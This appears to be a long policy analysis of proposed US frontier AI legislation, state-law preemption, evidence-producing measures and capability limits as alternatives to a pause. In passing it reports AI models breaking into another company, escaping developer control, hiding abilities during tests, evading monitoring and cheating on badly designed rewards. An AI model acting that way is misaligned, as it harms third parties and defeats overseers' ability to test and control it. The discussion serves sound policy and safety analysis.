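Anthropic has privately circulated a draft that resembles the FRONTIER Act in many ways. Baker Botts reports that the draft would require safety plans, model reports, incident reports and regular reviews by registered evaluators, and would protect whistleblowers. The biggest difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model in an emergency. The risk would have to be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

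Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement, since the government restricted the company's models in June without going to court. Having a judge decide would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. It could also delay action in an emergency, although federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is strong.

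## Should a federal law override state AI laws?

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, so Congress would have to decide what happens to their rules if it passed a federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a floor, which allows stricter state laws, or a ceiling, which blocks them.

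Suppose a state requires every large frontier developer to hire an outsider each year to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require that kind of review only for very large developers. A company with $200 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own risk framework. If the federal law were a floor, the company would also have to meet the state's requirement, perhaps with one audit that covered both. If it were a ceiling, the state couldn't enforce its requirement, and no outsider would have to judge the company's safeguards.

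### The three state laws

The state laws are very similar. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The main differences, drawn mostly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, are these:

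| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Filings on the company's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

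California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers and require developers to give employees a way to report problems anonymously inside the company.

OpenAI has endorsed this common approach as the basis for a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. A company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to use the 15 days that California allows.

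### Attempts to override state laws

Congress first considered a much broader ban, a ten-year moratorium on state laws that restrict or regulate AI, as part of a 2025 budget bill. Negotiators tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. An attempt to put preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

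Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight states' AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI rules are "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, and the task force has to persuade a judge to block one.

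But a state may back down before any judge rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

On March 20, 2026, the White House released a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains that the framework would have Congress override state AI laws that unduly burden companies. States would keep certain laws that apply to everyone, as well as control over their own use of AI. The framework advised against creating a new AI regulator. It has no legal force, and Morgan Lewis considered Senator Blackburn's draft the clearest example of how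 Congress might turn it into law.

The Great American AI Act draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have put a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated what happens at or after a model's release, but the line between development and release is hard to draw. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, for example, while one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not have. Trahan's office told Saxena that the freeze would also reach a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content, though neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk.

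The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, replaced the three-year freeze with Section 9, which covers fewer subjects but would last until Congress changed it. Some reports, including *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), still attribute the freeze to the FRONTIER Act, but the bill's July text has no three-year limit.

On November 19, Trahan proposed turning Section 9 into a floor, so that the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. Without the full text, it is unclear who would decide which law is more protective, or whether they would compare whole laws or single clauses. This matters because a state law can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. California's law gives developers longer to report incidents than the FRONTIER Act would, but it protects whistleblowers and the July bill doesn't.

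### What Section 9 would block

The text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

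The word "new" is ambiguous. The three existing state laws would remain in force if it means "adopted after the federal law", but much of them would be preempted if it means "in addition to the federal duties". Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at those laws, so the sponsors clearly intended the second meaning, though they could prevent a lawsuit by saying so in the bill.

The ban on state incident reporting is also broader than the federal duty that would replace state rules, because it covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty applies only to frontier developers. If a company lost control of its largest model, and that model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require the company to report it, and no state could require a report either.

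California's latest proposals show where Section 9's limits lie. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on November 18. They would require independent testing throughout a model's development and reports on more kinds of incident. Under them, the state could also set baseline safety standards, order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

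Section 9 would block the testing and reporting requirements. California could apparently still adopt a shutdown order or a cap, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The July bill would then stop states from requiring developers to provide information but let them try much more forceful measures. Developers would probably argue in court that a state shutdown power conflicts with the bill's federal emergency orders, and they might win.

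State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they concern what employees disclose and not what the developer does. State attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations of the outside review rules, the state's case would have to wait. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file its own case and settle it cheaply.

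### The case for one national rulebook

Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. At a debate on December 1, he argued that companies need requirements they can follow in all 50 states. His best example came from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect or keep to do so. He also worries that states will define AI products differently and that smaller businesses will withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

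CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA expects because businesses would adopt AI faster. If the effect on tax revenue were half as large, the total would fall to about $320 billion. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

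The $600 billion figure also concerns state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The three frontier laws apply to a handful of developers and have much less effect on whether a dentist or an insurance company uses AI. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Section 9, which would leave most other state AI laws in place.

As a rough calculation, if a developer needed 30 people, at $400,000 each, to comply with one state's frontier law, it would spend $12 million a year. That is about 0.4% of the AI spending of a company that barely qualifies as very large under the FRONTIER Act. Three similar laws would cost less than three times as much, since much of the work overlaps. Fifty completely different laws would cost $600 million, or 18%. The cost argument is therefore weak against the laws that exist, but it could become strong if many more states passed laws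 that differed from one another.

Some arguments for a federal ceiling are better than the one about cost. Developers train one model for the whole country, so a strict California rule can affect what Texans are able to use, even though they can't vote on it. Representative Houchin, a cosponsor, warns in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could help China overtake the United States.

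Congress can also offer developers a ceiling in exchange for stronger federal duties. The FRONTIER Act would protect people in the 47 states without a frontier law, and its continuous outside review and emergency orders go beyond what the other three states now require. Developers have less reason to support such a bill if states can keep adding requirements. Trahan's floor would not offer them this trade, although she still needs Republican votes.

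### The case for letting states go further

Opponents of a ceiling think Congress is too slow to be the only lawmaker. After the 2026 break-ins, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft stronger rules, which they delivered in two months. Trahan revised her proposal about as quickly, but it is still far from becoming law. Neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, expects a comprehensive federal law within a year, according to Keith.

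Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls state lawmakers a "backstop for tech accountability" when Congress stalls. Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts, as they already do when a company can't obey both a state law and a federal law. A state law that only requires an extra audit seldom creates that kind of conflict.

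Opponents of a federal override include Republicans such as Fiefia, who wrote HB 286, a Utah bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

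Fiefia was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

His position is less absolute than it appears in the letter. At the December debate he said states should keep control of issues such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Section 9 divides responsibility in roughly that way, and it would also override most of HB 286. A state lawmaker can reasonably want Congress to take over catastrophic risk and still pass state laws before it does.

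### What the state laws have shown so far

California has the most experience, but its law, SB 53, has a serious gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Developers must report incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that came true, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If a model breaks into another company without hurting anyone, its developer may not have to report it.

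OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other companies' security. This is some evidence that states can serve as testing grounds, since lawmakers elsewhere can now avoid California's mistake. The FRONTIER Act would require reports on loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

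States have also copied what seemed to work. Illinois added an audit requirement that California and New York had left out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which also appear in a Michigan bill. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But a policy can spread because it is easy to pass, so its popularity doesn't show it has prevented harm.

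The public can read the frameworks but can learn little from incident reports for now, because California doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a very large developer spends on AI in three hours, and it is too early to know whether fines make developers more careful.

A ceiling would end this experiment early. Under the July bill, states would lose the power to enforce their framework, audit and reporting rules on the day the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish federal frameworks. Congress could prevent that gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement started. A mistake like the one in SB 53 would be harder to fix under a ceiling, because only Congress could do it. A floor seems the better choice while the state laws remain this similar. The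 case for a ceiling would be stronger if states began to impose requirements that a developer couldn't meet with one set of tests and reports.

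## What evidence would these measures produce, and could they replace a pause?

A policy can be worth adopting for the evidence it produces, even if it prevents no harm itself. If developers had to report incidents, for example, officials would learn how often they lose control of their models, which may settle whether stricter rules are worthwhile. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether governments should wait for this kind of evidence before they regulate AI, or regulate in order to get it.

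### Waiting for evidence, or legislating to get it

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and sixteen co-authors argued that evidence of AI risks should meet a high standard before lawmakers commit to far-reaching policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard can keep governments from collecting the evidence needed to meet it.

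They also argued that existing evidence understates some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. A shuttle with a 10% chance of failing on each flight would have a 39% chance of completing nine, so Challenger's record was weak evidence that its next flight would be safe.

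Casper and colleagues mainly distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner. A pause and export controls are both substantive. Their paper lists 15 process rules for AI. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would cover about half of them, including registration, outside assessments and incident reports, but not whistleblower protection.

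The two groups agreed on more than this exchange suggests. By July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors were also urging governments to speed up the production of evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to delay regulation. They also wanted governments to help scientists reach a consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving that job to the field's largest conference. The two groups still disagree mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it forbids something.

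Some politicians have changed their positions as evidence has come in, some of it from AI models attacking real companies. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Lofgren now supports a much larger budget for CAISI, and Newsom ordered tougher rules after the 2026 break-ins. Both changes are consistent with wanting evidence first.

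### What a test is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when evidence is worth gathering. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, and delaying any model long enough to make it safe causes a loss of 20. With no test, the average loss from release is 10 (0.1 × 100), which is less than 20, so the developer should release the model.

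Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the developer delays every model it flags:

- The test flags 17% of models (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), and delaying them costs 0.17 × 20 = 3.4.
- It misses 2% of models that are dangerous (0.1 × 0.2), and releasing them costs 0.02 × 100 = 2.

The test reduces the expected loss from 10 to 5.4. If it catches only 30% of dangerous models, the expected loss is 9.4, so the test is barely worth running. If it catches less than 22.5%, false alarms add more loss than the test prevents, and the developer should ignore it.

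These savings also require somebody to act on the test result; otherwise the cost stays at 10. CAISI's tests reportedly had little influence when officials fought over releasing GPT-5.6.

The same arithmetic helps explain why people disagree about a pause. Without a test, someone who thinks 30% of new models are dangerous would delay all of them, since the loss is 20 from delay and 30 from release. The better test would reduce the loss to 12.2 by clearing most of the safe models for release. The weaker test wouldn't help, because a quarter of the models that passed it would still be dangerous.

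If a dangerous release caused a loss of 1,000, delaying every model would lead to a smaller loss than relying on even the better test (20 against 23.4), although only 10% of models were dangerous. Better tests can therefore persuade people who worry about serious but limited harm to accept testing instead of delay, but they are much less likely to persuade people who worry about extinction unless the tests are nearly perfect.

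### What each measure would reveal

| Measure | What it would show | How soon | To whom | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger CAISI | What models can do in tests, mainly hacking and weapons work | Now for some models, a year or more for most | Developers and officials, and the public if CAISI publishes | Whether to hold back a model or add safeguards |
| Verification research | Which rules inspectors could check, and how cheats might beat them | 2–3 years for prototypes, about 5 for detailed rules | Researchers and both governments | Whether to sign an agreement, including one to pause |
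| Export controls and chip tracking | Who buys or rents chips, and where the chips are | Now for license files, a year or more for tracking | BIS, and sometimes Congress | Which buyers get chips |
| FRONTIER Act | Incidents, safety plans, internal risks and assessors' findings | About a year for safety plans, two and a half for assessors' reports | Officials and assessors, with redacted versions for the public | Whether to restrict a model or tighten the law |

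The earliest evidence would not be the most useful for deciding on a pause. Export license files already exist, but they mostly concern China's access to compute. Assessors could best judge whether a developer was losing control of its models, but their reports would come last.

None of the measures in the table was designed to track how much AI research is now done by AI systems. Trahan's November outline would add some disclosure on this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, wants the government to get reports on how much of the research process companies have automated.

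### Where the measures help or hinder one another

Assessors licensed under the FRONTIER Act would need good test methods, which CAISI develops, but the bill gives CAISI no role. A limit on training would need a register of chips, and the records that BIS now requires from some foreign data centers could be the start of one.

Other parts of the package conflict. For instance, the confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 might keep the commerce secretary from basing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act on information a developer had shared with CAISI. Congress could fix this with an exception for emergencies, though developers might then share less.

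Export controls also make verification harder in one respect. Governments can get Nvidia's help to track the chips it sells, but they would need Beijing's help to count the ones Huawei makes. The more the controls push Chinese data centers toward Huawei, the more a chip register would depend on China's cooperation.

The choice of compute threshold creates another conflict. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he wants the regulatory threshold for large developers lowered to 10^25. He also says that the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. If he is right, the FRONTIER Act could have missed it too.

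A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would work well in a domestic law, since officials can ask a known company for its records, but much less well in a treaty, because satellites would probably miss a site just big enough to exceed it.

### Limits that depend on evidence

Under a conditional limit, governments or companies agree in advance what they will do if a stated result appears. For example, if a model completes a simulated attack on an industrial control system in half its attempts, a law could require the developer to hold it back until operators have had 90 days to fix their defenses. Bommasani's group pointed out that people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on the response. They would need to settle on a measurement, a trigger, a response and somebody to enforce it.

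On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

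OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p,

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning, on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The models began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

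Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which is very little time to develop a better way to monitor models.

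The proposal doesn't give a number for the first limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores. Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, as Pachocki acknowledges, because the companies use different training data and test texts.

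### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's own curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI for sharing its data but found the measure, which he calls pretraining loss, inadequate as the basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its score. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, makes this clear:

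| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, or respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models. Inspectors would find reinforcement learning the hardest kind of training to recognize from power readings, so a limit on pretraining could also push developers toward work that is harder to verify.

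Kaplan would combine capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check them. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

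Using several triggers makes a limit harder to evade but raises more false alarms. If three independent tests each caught 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, stopping whenever any test flagged a model would catch 94% of dangerous models and delay 27% of safe ones. Real tests would overlap, so they would catch fewer dangerous models. Kaplan's approach still seems better than a single number, and it could include perplexity as an early warning, since a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

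### Critics who think even these measures excessive

Some critics favor doing less than any of these measures would. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there is no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, the 10% in the example above is a guess that could be used to justify almost any policy.

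David Sacks responded to this autumn's calls for a slowdown by pointing to product liability, which lets people sue over harmful products. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses whether liability would be enough, and what cancer cures might be lost to an 18-month pause. An advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict which dangers matter. But it mostly takes effect after the harm is done, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets.

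Liability can also discourage companies from recording evidence. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A duty to assess and record risks would counter that incentive, so liability works better alongside reporting rules than in place of them.

A more political objection is that reporting rules lead to stricter ones. They quite likely would, since supporters want the evidence to inform later decisions. But Congress would still have to vote for the stricter rules, and the reports could also show that such rules are unnecessary.

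### Could the four measures be enough?

The case for relying on these measures is strongest for dangers that appear gradually and that testers can detect. Hacking ability fits fairly well, because government testers can already measure much of it and a short delay gives defenders time to fix flaws. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could hold back one dangerous model without stopping the useful and harmless projects that a general pause would halt.

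Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also objects to a pause but does not conclude that current proposals are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He still wants a law that slows development and prevents AI from improving itself without human oversight. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he would also let a regulator block the release of a model that proved too dangerous and require risk assessments before each training run.

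The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come closest to a pause, but they depend on a commerce secretary choosing to act, and no test result would oblige anyone to stop. The four measures also can't yet replace a pause where a model hides its abilities during tests or a developer loses control of a model before release, because they offer little protection from either danger.

### Preparing for a pause

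Another view is that the measures are worth having because a pause may become necessary. OpenAI has called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". If Congress passed a pause today, officials would have few ways to detect hidden training and no agreed test for when to lift the pause. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would last until a new department had staff and rules, so training inspectors and developing tests now could make that pause shorter and easier to enforce.

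The danger is that preparation for a slowdown never ends. Amodei and others argue that export controls should widen the US lead over China so that American companies have room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. American companies also compete with one another. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic may have less than a month's lead to use for safety when it decides to slow down.

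Congress could reduce this problem by writing the trigger and the response into law before anyone reaches the threshold. A later Congress could still repeal them, but it would have to do so openly and with the evidence available.

### Too slow, or falsely comforting?

People who want a pause now doubt there is time for this. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of pretraining breakthroughs as early as 2027. He thinks progress on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up with the full acceleration this would allow. The first assessors' reports under the FRONTIER Act would come well after that. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it doesn't yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely. Mowshowitz concludes that every plan except not building superintelligence ends in handing control to AI or in something just as bad.

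Voluntary measures can also look more impressive than they are. Anthropic says it has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. Anthropic's stock market prospectus also mentions a delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. A law with outside assessors would provide better evidence than either statement.

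Like these measures, a pause would be slow to enact, because President Trump opposes one and could veto it. So someone who expects a catastrophe in 2027 and is campaigning for a pause has little reason to oppose faster testing, unless the testing makes a pause less likely to pass.

That could happen if officials overrated their tests. In the earlier example, suppose 30% of new models are dangerous, and the government mistakes the weaker test for the better one and releases every model that passes it. The average loss would be 24.2, compared with 20 if it delayed every model. To guard against this, CAISI and private assessors could regularly try their tests on models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous, and publish how many the tests missed.
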